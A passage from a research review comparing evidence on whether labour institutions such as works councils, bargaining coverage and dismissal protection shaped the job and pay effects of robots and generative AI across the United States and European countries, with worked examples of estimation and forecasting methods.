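These results suggest that wide bargaining coverage and works councils did not stop robots from widening pay gaps, though they may have kept the gaps small. A study of one country cannot show whether they did, because all Dutch workers lived under much the same national rules. The effects on pay resemble those in Germany, where routine production workers also lost and their colleagues in other jobs gained.

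### Comparisons across many countries

A few national studies seem to fit the division between liberal and coordinated economies, but with two countries on each side, even a perfect pattern would occur by chance one time in six, as shown earlier. The EU research project TECHNEQUALITY finds compelling evidence that robots reduced employment in the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany had no overall loss of jobs, and cheaper robots raised employment in Japan, which Hall and Soskice count as coordinated.

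The pattern also weakens when more studies are added. Jaccoud and colleagues cite a study that found robots reduced employment in France, while Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found automation there created jobs, even for unskilled production workers. The second result came from a measure of equipment that included machines other than robots. Since results for the same country can differ this much, some of the differences between countries probably come from the choice of data.

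Institutions may also change other outcomes more than employment. Hyee's OECD chapter *Technological change and the labour market* describes a study by Doorley and colleagues of 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018. Robots reduced employment only slightly but lowered wages more, mainly in the bottom half of the pay scale. Income support made up for part of the loss, especially in western Europe. Tax and benefit systems are therefore relevant institutions too, although they protect household income rather than jobs.

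Haslberger found that robots lowered the relative pay of routine factory workers more where the law strongly protected temporary workers. This finding, based on earnings surveys in OECD countries and robot counts from 1993 to 2016, is the opposite of what a simple institutional argument would predict. One possible reason is that employers who cannot easily cut temporary staff hold down pay instead. Another is that strict rules on temporary work are common in southern Europe, where wages and industries also differ from those in other countries.

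Haslberger found that automation hollowed out the middle of the pay scale only in countries where routine jobs were in the middle. Economists often expect this pattern because many routine jobs used to pay average wages. If robots push the pay of these jobs towards the bottom, automation eliminates low-paid jobs instead. Two countries with the same job losses could therefore see opposite changes in inequality, depending on where their institutions had placed those jobs on the pay scale beforehand.

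Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, covers 32 European countries and 18 industries between 1994 and 2019. Countries and industries with more robots had fewer routine jobs, and the loss was smaller where more of the work was exposed to AI. These relationships differed between western Europe and central and eastern Europe. Mammadov connects this partly to institutions, but the eastern countries also had lower incomes, fewer robots and more routine work, so comparing the regions cannot show which of these mattered. The study treats AI exposure as fixed for each industry, and its data end before generative AI, so it provides little evidence of how today's AI tools and robots affect jobs together.

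### Single institutions and combinations

These studies test whether one condition changes the effect of robots. Dauth and colleagues looked at union membership and Findeisen and colleagues at works councils, while Haslberger's result concerns the protection of temporary workers. Findeisen and colleagues came closest to testing a combination, but they combined works councils with the state of the labour market. None of the studies therefore estimates the added benefit of having two institutions together.

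For the separate institutions, the evidence on robots supports some protections much better than others.

| Condition | Workers affected | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Works councils | Current employees keep jobs and pay, especially older ones | Fairly strong, but only for Germany |
| Strong unions in the area | Current employees, and possibly newcomers | Weak, because the difference could be chance |
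| Protection of temporary workers | Routine factory workers lose relative pay | Moderate for the pattern, weak for the cause |
| Income support | Low-paid households recover part of their losses | Moderate, and it concerns income, not jobs |

Plants within Germany could provide better evidence on combinations. Some have both a works council and a collective agreement, some have only one, and some have neither. Researchers could compare what happened to workers in all four kinds of plant after robots arrived, using thousands of plants under the same national laws instead of a few countries. They would still have to explain why some plants have both, since the largest employers are the most likely to.

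## Generative AI in the United States and Europe

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gives every country the same starting date, so economists can repeat a study of generative AI in other countries, often with the same list of exposed jobs. Several have repeated an American study that found large losses among young workers. Their results differ, and the Finnish researchers attribute their country's better result to Nordic labour institutions.

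### Exposed and less exposed jobs at one employer

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have updated the original study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, several times since August 2025. They use records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers.

They rank occupations mainly by a score from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. The score is based on GPT-4's ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could do this and as 0.5 if the chatbot would need extra software. If 6 of an occupation's 20 tasks count as 1 and 8 count as 0.5, its score is (6 + 4)/20, or 0.5. In a Norwegian version of the scores, office cleaners get 0.03 and general office clerks 0.60. The researchers then sort occupations into five groups by exposure.

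People in exposed jobs often work for different companies from everyone else, so a slump in the software industry could look like an effect of AI. To avoid this, the researchers compare groups of staff at the same company in the same month. For each age group, they estimate:

log(expected staff at company f in exposure group q in month t) = a(f,q) + b(f,t) + c(q,t)

a(f,q) is the company's usual number of staff in that exposure group, and b(f,t) is the effect of anything that affected the whole company that month. The main estimate is c(q,t), the change in staffing in the more exposed groups since October 2022 relative to the least exposed group.

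Suppose a company had 50 people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs and 50 in the least exposed jobs in October 2022, and now has 32 and 40. The ratio between the two groups has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so the estimate is a 20 per cent fall. In the equation, the loss of a fifth of the less exposed staff counts as a company-wide change. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's gives the triple difference described earlier.

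The estimate is only relative, so if AI makes a company more profitable and it hires ten more people in the least exposed jobs, the gap between more and less exposed jobs widens even though no exposed job has disappeared. The method also needs companies with enough young staff in every exposure group, so most small employers are excluded.

### Young workers in the United States

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall.

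The 19 per cent figure comes from a simple comparison across all the companies in the sample. The study's earlier headline figures, a fall of 13 per cent with data to July 2025 and 16 per cent with data to September 2025, came from the within-employer equation. In the latest version, that equation still points to a decline in the two most exposed groups, but the precision of its estimates depends on which companies the researchers include. Improvements in data processing also changed its results more than they changed the simple comparison. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

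The gap arose because companies hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, while the rate at which young workers left those jobs did not rise. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. Total employment in the sample still rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workforce.

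Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to Claude. In occupations where people mostly work through tasks with it, youth employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Economists would expect this pattern if AI displaces some workers and augments others.

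There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, from 18 to 9 per cent. If AI mainly replaces knowledge from formal education, this control removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is more accurate. The smaller figure is more accurate if something else, such as disrupted teaching in the pandemic, hurt young graduates. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30, so nearly half of the fall only reversed that rise.

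The sample matters even more for comparisons with Europe. ADP's data over-represent large employers and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, they show that employment of the youngest workers fell by 13.2 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a fall of 2.2 points, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services but not for education, health and public administration. The government also changed the survey's weighting in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

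Most of the Nordic studies use registers of the whole workforce, so some of the apparent difference between America and Europe may come from comparing the clients of one payroll company, ADP, with an entire country. Some of these studies leave out public employers, however, which makes their samples more like ADP's. The fairest American figure to compare with those studies probably lies between the one for ADP's clients and the one for the whole American workforce.

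Results also vary within the United States, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21 per cent in the West and 7 per cent in the South. Both regions have the same federal labour law, so a gap this large can arise without any difference in national institutions.

### Sweden, Finland and Norway

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, estimated almost the same equation with records of every employee in Sweden. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. Relative employment fell by 4.9 per cent among people aged 26 to 30 and rose by 1.3 per cent among those over 50. Most of the decline came late, so for the youngest group it averaged only 1.0 per cent over the whole period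 since ChatGPT's release.

The Swedish estimates fail the usual check on earlier trends. In every age group, exposed and less exposed jobs were already moving differently before November 2022, and the earlier movements were about as large as the average change afterwards.

Lodefalk and colleagues give two reasons to trust the result for young people. First, young people's employment in exposed jobs had been rising relative to other jobs, so it would have kept rising if the old trend had continued. Second, when the researchers set the start date to July 2022 instead, the estimates stayed flat through 2023 and fell sharply only in 2024 and 2025. These findings make the later decline harder to dismiss, but they do not show that AI caused it.

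The results for Finland are quite different. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, replicated the American study as closely as they could, using tax records on about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month up to September 2025. Employment in more and less exposed jobs moved together in every age group. In comparisons within employers, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose slightly, if it changed at all. Pay did not diverge either.

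The Finnish age groups are not quite comparable with the American ones. Only a fifth of students starting a bachelor's degree in Finland come straight from school, compared with over 90 per cent in the United States. Many Finns aged 22 to 25 are therefore still students who work mainly in the summer, and Finns aged 26 to 30 are probably a better match for young American graduates. Employment among these older Finns fell by about the same amount in the jobs most and least exposed to AI.

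An effect should be easier to detect in Norway, where 35 per cent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. That was the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15 per cent. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) followed private-sector jobs up to February 2026. Among people aged 21 to 30, employment rose by an estimated 2 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, with a 95 per cent range from a 2 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise.

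Hernæs and Kostøl did find losses in particular occupations. The number of software developers aged 21 to 30 fell quickly after 2022, as in the United States, and young customer service agents did worse than older ones. Young people in the occupations where Claude's users most often delegate whole tasks also began to fall further behind in the second half of 2025, although the average estimate for that group is not statistically significant. A small effect could easily go undetected in the Norwegian data, because the gap between the most and least exposed jobs had swung by more than 10 per cent before ChatGPT was released.

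The other Norwegian study, *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026), covers 2015 to March 2025 and uses three methods, including the within-employer comparison. Its estimates for young workers were negative, small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also tested one method with start dates before ChatGPT, and in most age groups these false dates produced larger effects than the real one. Older trends therefore probably explain at least part of the apparent decline.

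| Country and study | Data up to | Measure of exposure | Ages | Employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-4 ratings of tasks | 22–25 | −19% (simple gap) |
| Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues | Early 2025 | Index of AI test results | 22–25 | −5.5% (within employers) |
| Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen | September 2025 | GPT-4 ratings and use of Claude | 22–25 and 26–30 | No fall |
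| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | GPT-4 ratings of tasks | 21–30 | +2% (−2% to +7%) |
| Norway, Facius and Iacono | March 2025 | Scores for occupations | 22–25 | Small fall, could be zero |

The Nordic results differ less than they appear to in the table. The Swedish figure is for the first half of 2025, while the first Norwegian figure is an average over more than three years. Sweden's average since ChatGPT's release, a fall of 1.0 per cent, is well within the Norwegian range.

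The studies also differ in which jobs they count as exposed. The Swedish index gives its highest scores to authors, statisticians, economists and software developers. In Norway, where Hernæs and Kostøl used the GPT-4 ratings, the largest occupations in the most exposed fifth include office clerks and sales representatives. If employers were cutting back on junior analysts while still hiring clerks, or the reverse, the two studies would find different effects even in the same country.

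### Interest rates

Central banks began raising interest rates shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and companies usually hire less when borrowing costs more. The Swedish central bank started in April 2022, seven months before the launch, so Lodefalk and colleagues used 4.6 million job advertisements to check when those for occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind. Relative to advertisements for other occupations, they fell by about 12 per cent after the rate rise and by a further 6 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, though the second fall could be chance.

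This suggests that interest rates did more than AI to reduce job advertisements in Sweden. But when the researchers replaced the Swedish index with the American exposure scores, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release, so the conclusion depends on how they measure exposure.

In the United States, the estimated fall among young workers stayed at 18 per cent after controlling for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. That control may be too weak, because it is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, not office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

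Norway's central bank started raising interest rates from zero in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Part of any effect of these increases on hiring would therefore fall in the period researchers use as the baseline, and researchers comparing Norway with the United States could mistake this for a difference in how employers responded to AI.

### Two Danish answers

Danish researchers have data on actual use of AI as well as exposure, but their results still differ.

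Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of hours and pay. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. They found that adoption had almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out changes of more than 2 per cent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, much as it did in the United States, but workplaces that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. Staff at those workplaces took on new tasks and were more likely to change occupation.

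Denmark's central bank found a much larger effect among early adopters. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used a government survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later fell below that trend. Compared with non-adopters in the same industry, adopters' employment was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025.

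Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff accounted for the whole gap, with employment about 15 per cent below trend. They hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, employment in exposed occupations was about 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations, and young graduates lost the most. Total employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, although they too moved jobs out of exposed occupations. Wages did not change.

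Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall. A small firm that wants to stay small might adopt AI and hire less for the same reason. The employment paths are another weakness because they are based on only two years, which included the recovery from the pandemic. A firm that grew unusually fast in 2021 would probably have fallen below its path anyway. The same is true of firms without AI, so this would distort the comparison only if the adopters' earlier growth was more temporary. The adopters' close match to their paths before 2023 is not a real test of the paths, because the researchers drew them from those same years.

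The Danish studies differ partly because of timing. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates end two years after ChatGPT's release, when the central bank's gap was about half its later size. A survey of workers also reaches more people at large employers, where the central bank found no loss of total employment. These differences do not fully explain the conflict, since Humlum and Vestergaard looked at workplaces as well as workers, and the central bank's 6 per cent is well above their limit of 2 per cent. Definitions may also matter, because Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbots, while the central bank included any AI that a firm reports.

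If the central bank is right, the within-employer method could miss much of the effect in other countries. In Finland, the equation included only companies with at least ten employees of the relevant age in every month. The simpler Finnish comparison included small companies and showed no gap, so leaving them out of the equation cannot fully explain the Finnish result. Even in Denmark, the small companies that adopted AI employ too few people to change total employment.

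### The same method on both sides of the Atlantic

Two studies avoid some of these problems by using the same kind of data for many countries. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses online CVs to follow staff at large companies in the United States and the European Union from January 2021 to October 2025. It estimates the within-employer equation separately for each region and groups people by the seniority of their jobs instead of by age.

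| Most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed, October 2025 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior staff, one level up | −4.0% | −5.3% |

The effects are nearly the same on both continents, and the American figures are much smaller than the 19 per cent gap in the payroll data. The choice of data and method therefore seems to matter more than the continent. This weakens the second premise of the institutional argument, that outcomes differed.

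The comparison has limits. It covers only companies with more than 500 positions, so it leaves out the small firms behind the Danish result. Many multinationals appear in both samples and may follow one hiring policy everywhere, which would hide the effect of national rules on other employers. The European figure also pools countries with very different institutions, such as Denmark and Germany. Bagnoli and colleagues ranked exposure partly by the tone of news coverage about AI and jobs, which no other study here does.

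They did find one contrast that fits the institutional argument. Among customer service representatives one level above junior, employment grew in large European companies but not detectably in American ones. European employers may have promoted support staff instead of replacing them, although the study does not test that explanation.

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) study 41 countries using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records. They count a company as an AI adopter if its advertisements mention work with generative AI, and then look at its foreign affiliates. If an American parent company adopts AI, its affiliate in Portugal probably did not prompt the decision, so conditions in Portugal are less likely to explain both the adoption and the change in the affiliate's jobs.

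The share of junior staff fell at affiliates of adopters compared with similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because the adopters' affiliates employed more senior people. If an office with 40 junior and 60 senior staff adds 11 senior staff, the junior share falls from 40 to 36 per cent even though no junior jobs are lost. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also find signs of modest growth in total employment. A falling junior share is therefore a poor measure of harm to young workers, though the lack of new junior jobs could still hurt school-leavers and graduates if their numbers grow.

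This result is hard to reconcile with the Danish central bank's finding that early adopters fell below their earlier growth path. But affiliates of multinationals are usually part of large organisations, and large Danish adopters did not lose staff overall either. Firm size may matter more than country, but neither study tests this across countries.

### Do Nordic institutions protect the young?

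Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that employment protection may explain why Finland differs from the United States. American firms can dismiss people and hire others with AI skills, while Finnish firms are more likely to freeze hiring, wait for people to leave, or retrain their staff. In *Tekoäly ei ole vaikuttanut nuorten työmarkkina-asemaan Suomessa* (2026), a Finnish-language summary published the same day, Kauhanen and Rouvinen more firmly attribute the difference to the Nordic labour market model and strong dismissal protection. They also accept that these institutions may only have delayed the effects.

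Lower use of AI does not seem to be the reason. Bick and colleagues found that Americans use generative AI at work more than Europeans do, but 37 per cent of Finnish workers used it in 2025, close to the 36 per cent that one American survey found that December.

The proposed mechanism fits the evidence badly. Young Americans' employment in exposed jobs fell behind because companies hired fewer of them, not because companies dismissed more. If Finnish firms had responded to AI by freezing recruitment, young Finns' employment in exposed jobs should have fallen behind too, but it kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Retraining could explain why current employees kept their jobs, but not why employers continued to hire beginners.

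Strict employment protection could even make employers more reluctant to hire beginners. Suppose a new graduate will bring a firm a net gain of €10,000 if the job lasts, but there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will make the job unnecessary before the firm gains anything. If dismissal costs €2,000, the expected gain from hiring is 0.6 × €10,000 − 0.4 × €2,000, or €5,200. If dismissal costs €20,000, the firm expects to lose €2,000 and does not hire.

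Job advertisements from 39 countries provide some support for this. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found that advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by an average of 6.1 per cent after ChatGPT's release (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). The fall was larger in countries with stricter employment protection and smaller in those with better digital infrastructure. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that these country differences are only suggestive, because a sample of 39 countries has little statistical power. Klein Teeselink and Carey also measured advertisements, and a firm may advertise less without employing fewer people.

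The Finnish explanation does not fit all the Nordic countries. Kauhanen and Rouvinen point out that Denmark has weak dismissal protection, yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no American-style effect there. The central bank's result could support the explanation, since it shows losses in a country with loose rules, but those losses also came from reduced hiring and occurred only at small firms.

Sweden is a bigger problem for the argument, because it has wide bargaining coverage and substantial employment protection, yet employment among the young still fell. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that employment protection may be part of the reason. When an employer cuts jobs, Swedish law generally protects people with longer service first. If demand for exposed work falls slightly, for any reason, the youngest staff can bear most of the loss.

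Seniority rules can explain the Swedish losses only if employers dismissed workers, whereas the American and Danish losses came from reduced hiring. The Swedish estimates can't distinguish the two because they count the number of people in work, which falls either way. Records of when each person joined and left would show whether seniority rules matter. If they do, recent recruits should leave jobs exposed to AI more often in Sweden than in countries without such rules.

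Pay bargaining is another reason to expect job losses in the Nordic countries. Hernæs and Kostøl argue that minimum pay rates agreed for whole sectors, together with strong protection for workers, make Norwegian employers more likely to change the number of jobs than to change pay. But they found no clear loss of jobs, and neither the American nor the Finnish study found a change in pay.

The United States has the largest estimated fall of the five countries. But even if institutions made no difference, the only liberal economy among the five would have a one-in-five chance of showing the largest fall. The studies would also need to use the same age groups, exposure scores and range of firm sizes before researchers could attribute much of the remaining difference to dismissal rules.

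## Whether the comparisons improve forecasts

The last premise of the institutional argument is that the combinations of institutions that shaped earlier automation will also shape the effects of AI. If so, knowing a country's institutions should improve forecasts of those effects.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen attributed the lack of job losses among young Finns to dismissal protection, while Lodefalk and colleagues suggested that dismissal rules may partly explain the losses among young Swedes. Both explanations may be right, but a forecaster who knew only that both countries protected employees from dismissal could not have predicted that young workers would lose jobs in Sweden and not in Finland.

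### What counts as a better forecast

Researchers can test a forecasting method by hiding one country's result, predicting it from the other countries and recording the error. They then repeat this for every other country and average the errors.

A method that uses institutions improves forecasts only if its average error is smaller than that of simple rivals that ignore labour law. One rival is to predict no effect at all. Others are to predict the same effect as in the United States, or the average effect in all the other countries studied. The improvement is:

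1 − (average error using institutions ÷ average error of the best rival)

If the best rival forecast is off by 4 points on average and the institutional forecast by 3, the improvement is 25 per cent. If the improvement is zero or negative, the forecaster could have left out institutions without losing accuracy.

The hidden country's results have to be kept out of every step of the forecast, including the choice of which institutions to consider. With five countries and twenty measures of labour law, at least one measure will probably match the pattern of results by chance. If a researcher picks that measure after seeing all five results, the forecast for the hidden country already depends on that country's result.

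### When an effect can move between countries

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when transport, or applying one place's estimate to another, is legitimate. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. They can take the effect on each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

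P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means the researchers assigned treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The star marks New York, and the sum runs over all age groups.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose AI caused the gaps that Denmark's central bank found, about 15 per cent at small adopters and none at larger ones. The formula then predicts a fall of 6 per cent in a country where small firms employ 40 per cent of adopters' workers, and 10.5 per cent where they employ 70 per cent.

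The formula works only if each group responds the same way in both places. That may be a reasonable assumption for age or firm size, but labour institutions are thought to change the response itself. A small firm bound by strict seniority rules might cut 5 per cent of its jobs instead of 15, and researchers could not learn that from the Danish data. They would need results from small firms that operate under such rules. Similarly, American data include no workplaces with German-style works councils, so reweighting those data cannot show what the councils do.

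Adjusting for a characteristic that only stands in for the real cause can introduce error. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a case in which only age affects the response to treatment, but researchers record language skill instead. If New Yorkers learn the language younger than people in Los Angeles, the two cities may have the same mix of ages despite differing in language skill. Weighting by language skill would then correct for an age difference that does not exist.

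Bargaining coverage may mislead forecasters in the same way. In Sweden, both coverage and union membership are high. In France, the government extends agreements to many firms whose workers mostly don't belong to a union. If protection comes from union members at the workplace, a forecast for France that relies on Swedish coverage will be wrong even though the coverage figures are similar.

### One experiment in 61 countries

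Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2019), in *From Local to Global*, tested how well results from some countries predict results in others. They studied a question about families, for which they had far more data than anyone has on AI. Many parents want at least one child of each sex, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. The sex of a child is close to random in most countries, so researchers can repeat this natural experiment wherever there is a census.

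They repeated it with 142 censuses from 61 countries. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by 4 percentage points, but the effect was small or zero in sub-Saharan Africa and larger in richer countries. With 128 of the censuses, they also measured the effect on whether mothers worked. That effect was statistically distinguishable from zero in only about a tenth of them.

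Dehejia and colleagues then predicted each census result from the others. Data on individuals, such as the mother's age and education, improved the predictions of births somewhat but did not improve those of work. National characteristics, including income per person and the share of women in work, reduced the errors much more.

This supports the idea that forecasters should consider countries as well as the people in them. It is weaker support for considering labour institutions. The only institutional measure in that set was whether a country's legal system had British or French origins, and the share of women in work is closely related to one of the predicted outcomes.

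A bad match can also produce large errors. In the study, when the country used for the prediction differed from the target by about $9,500 in income per person, the error changed by about 8 percentage points, twice the average effect. Geographic distance was a poor guide to similarity unless it exceeded about 10,000 kilometres.

Forecasts were more accurate when a statistical model chose the best-matching earlier census than when they used the average of all earlier censuses or the result from the nearest country. But they were unreliable until about 1985, when the researchers had 54 earlier censuses. After that, the errors ranged from about −3 to +2 points, which is large compared with an average effect of 4 points. Economists have comparable estimates of generative AI's effect on young workers' employment for only a handful of countries.

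Earlier censuses from the same country made the nearest-country forecasts much more accurate. If the same is true for AI, a country's own first results may predict its later ones better than results from the nearest countries do.

### Predicting Sweden from its neighbours

A forecaster could try to predict Sweden's figure for early 2025, a 5.5 per cent relative fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, from the results for other countries. The American estimate, from nearly the same equation with data to July 2025, was a fall of 13 per cent. The Finnish and Norwegian studies found no clear fall, so both are counted as zero here.

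The forecaster would miss by 7.5 points using the American figure. A forecaster who used Finland and Norway, whose unions and pay bargaining resemble Sweden's, would predict no fall and miss by 5.5. In this case, that is no more accurate than assuming that AI had no effect, which would also give an error of 5.5.

The table repeats the exercise for Finland and Norway. Each figure is the size of the miss in percentage points.

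| Country to predict | Measured fall | No effect | Same as the United States | Average of the other two Nordic countries | Average of the other three countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5.5% | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Finland | 0 | 0 | 13 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 | 13 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Average miss | | 1.8 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Forecasting from a country's institutional neighbours is much more accurate than using the American figure and slightly more accurate than averaging all the other countries, but its error is twice that of forecasting no effect. The average of the other three countries comes close to the Swedish result but misses badly elsewhere, so one accurate forecast is weak evidence that a method works.

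How poorly the American figure forecasts depends on which American estimate the forecaster uses. The study that followed staff at large companies through online CVs found a fall of 3.1 per cent for American entry-level staff. With that estimate, the "same as the United States" forecast has an average error of 2.9 points, smaller than that of the forecast based on the Nordic neighbours. The two American estimates differ by more than the results for Sweden and Finland do, so the choice of data matters at least as much here as the choice of country.

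All of these rankings are uncertain. The Swedish study measures exposure differently from the other two. The Norwegian estimates are too imprecise to treat as exactly zero, and doing so makes the forecast of no effect look better than it should. It is also unclear which Swedish figure the forecasts should be compared with. If it is the average fall since ChatGPT's release, 1.0 per cent, the forecast of no effect and the forecast based on the Nordic neighbours each miss by only 1 percentage point, while the forecast based on the American figure misses by 12.

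The estimates of zero effect may not last either. Roberto Iacono, who co-wrote one of the Norwegian studies, told Norwegian SciTech News that it was "simply too early to tell", and that in the data exposed occupations tend to become harder for young people to enter.

### Predicting who uses the technology

Country information has predicted adoption better than it has predicted jobs. Besides the test on firms' use of AI described earlier, Garg and colleagues tested their country-specific exposure scores on a World Bank survey of the technology firms use in each part of their business. The scores were more accurate than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 left-out countries, and their overall error was 12.6 per cent lower.

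Across 95 countries, a work activity also tended to take up a larger share of Claude use where its score was higher. The association was modest for broad activities (0.19 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match) and very weak for individual tasks (0.02).

Income per person and internet use were the strongest predictors of how many of a country's tasks were exposed to automation. A forecaster could therefore use country information to estimate adoption but still have no reliable way to predict how many jobs each adopter will cut.

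### The record of exposure scores

Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs compare occupations instead of countries. In the best-known early example, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne used a statistical classifier to estimate how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47 per cent of American employment was at risk. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share of highly automatable jobs at 9 per cent. They rated the tasks that individual workers reported doing, because people with the same job title do different things and most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

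American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that such figures encouraged fears of losing between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs. Both studies estimated what technology could do rather than job losses, and Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear.

Later employment figures still show whether the most exposed occupations shrank fastest. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.26 between Frey and Osborne's risk scores and job growth from 2013 to 2021. Occupations with higher scores tended to grow less, but the scores account for only about 7 per cent of the variation between occupations. Insurance underwriters, with the highest risk by ITIF's account, grew by 16.4 per cent, while recreational therapists, with the lowest, fell by 8.9 per cent. ITIF is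 a think tank that generally favours new technology, and the pandemic distorted the 2021 figures. But between 2013 and 2018, before the pandemic, the scores also added nothing to the older method of rating jobs by how routine they are.

In Britain, a forecast that exposed occupations would shrink would have been wrong about the direction of change. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to score occupations and found that those with high exposure in 2017 had gained a larger share of employment by 2023–24. The rank correlation was 0.55, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 across the models. Most of that period came before generative AI, when professional and office jobs were growing anyway. An occupation's earlier growth is therefore another simple baseline for judging forecasts.

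Newer scores look more promising, but the results have not been stable. *AI Exposure Scores* describes an index by Dominski and Lee that rates occupations at five stages of AI capability, from older machine learning to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It reports that employment fell and unemployment rose in highly exposed occupations between early 2023 and early 2025, especially where the work involved complex reasoning. The current version of Dominski and Lee's paper, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), instead finds the decline among young workers in clerical and customer service jobs, not in the technical occupations where AI advanced most. Total employment in exposed occupations fell by about 1.9 per cent, which could be due to chance.

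Age seems to matter as much as occupation. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses American survey data up to September 2026, finds that older workers had a smaller relative loss in exposed jobs than the youngest workers, a difference that a single score for each occupation would not capture.

The scores also differ on which jobs are exposed. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between two well-known measures from before ChatGPT, one based on patents and the other on AI test results. Schaal's own index puts management, science and engineering jobs at the top. It correlates at 0.72 with the GPT-4 ratings used in most of the country studies, but not positively with the older indices, so a forecaster who ranked occupations in 2019 would have picked the wrong workers to prepare.

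### OpenAI's framework for the EU

Exposure scores leave out the legal and economic conditions that decide how quickly firms adopt AI, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI and jobs*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to add some of them in June 2026. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, sorts 2,473 European occupations into four groups in three steps:

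1. An occupation faces "less immediate change" if AI could help with less than half of its work.
2. For the rest, the framework estimates what happens to employment when AI makes the exposed tasks 10 per cent more productive. This adds the labour saved on existing work to the labour needed for extra sales. If the total is positive, the occupation may grow.
3. If the total is zero or negative, the occupation will probably reorganise if it needs a person for physical, legal or personal reasons, or if the estimated loss is under 0.5 per cent. Otherwise it has higher automation potential.

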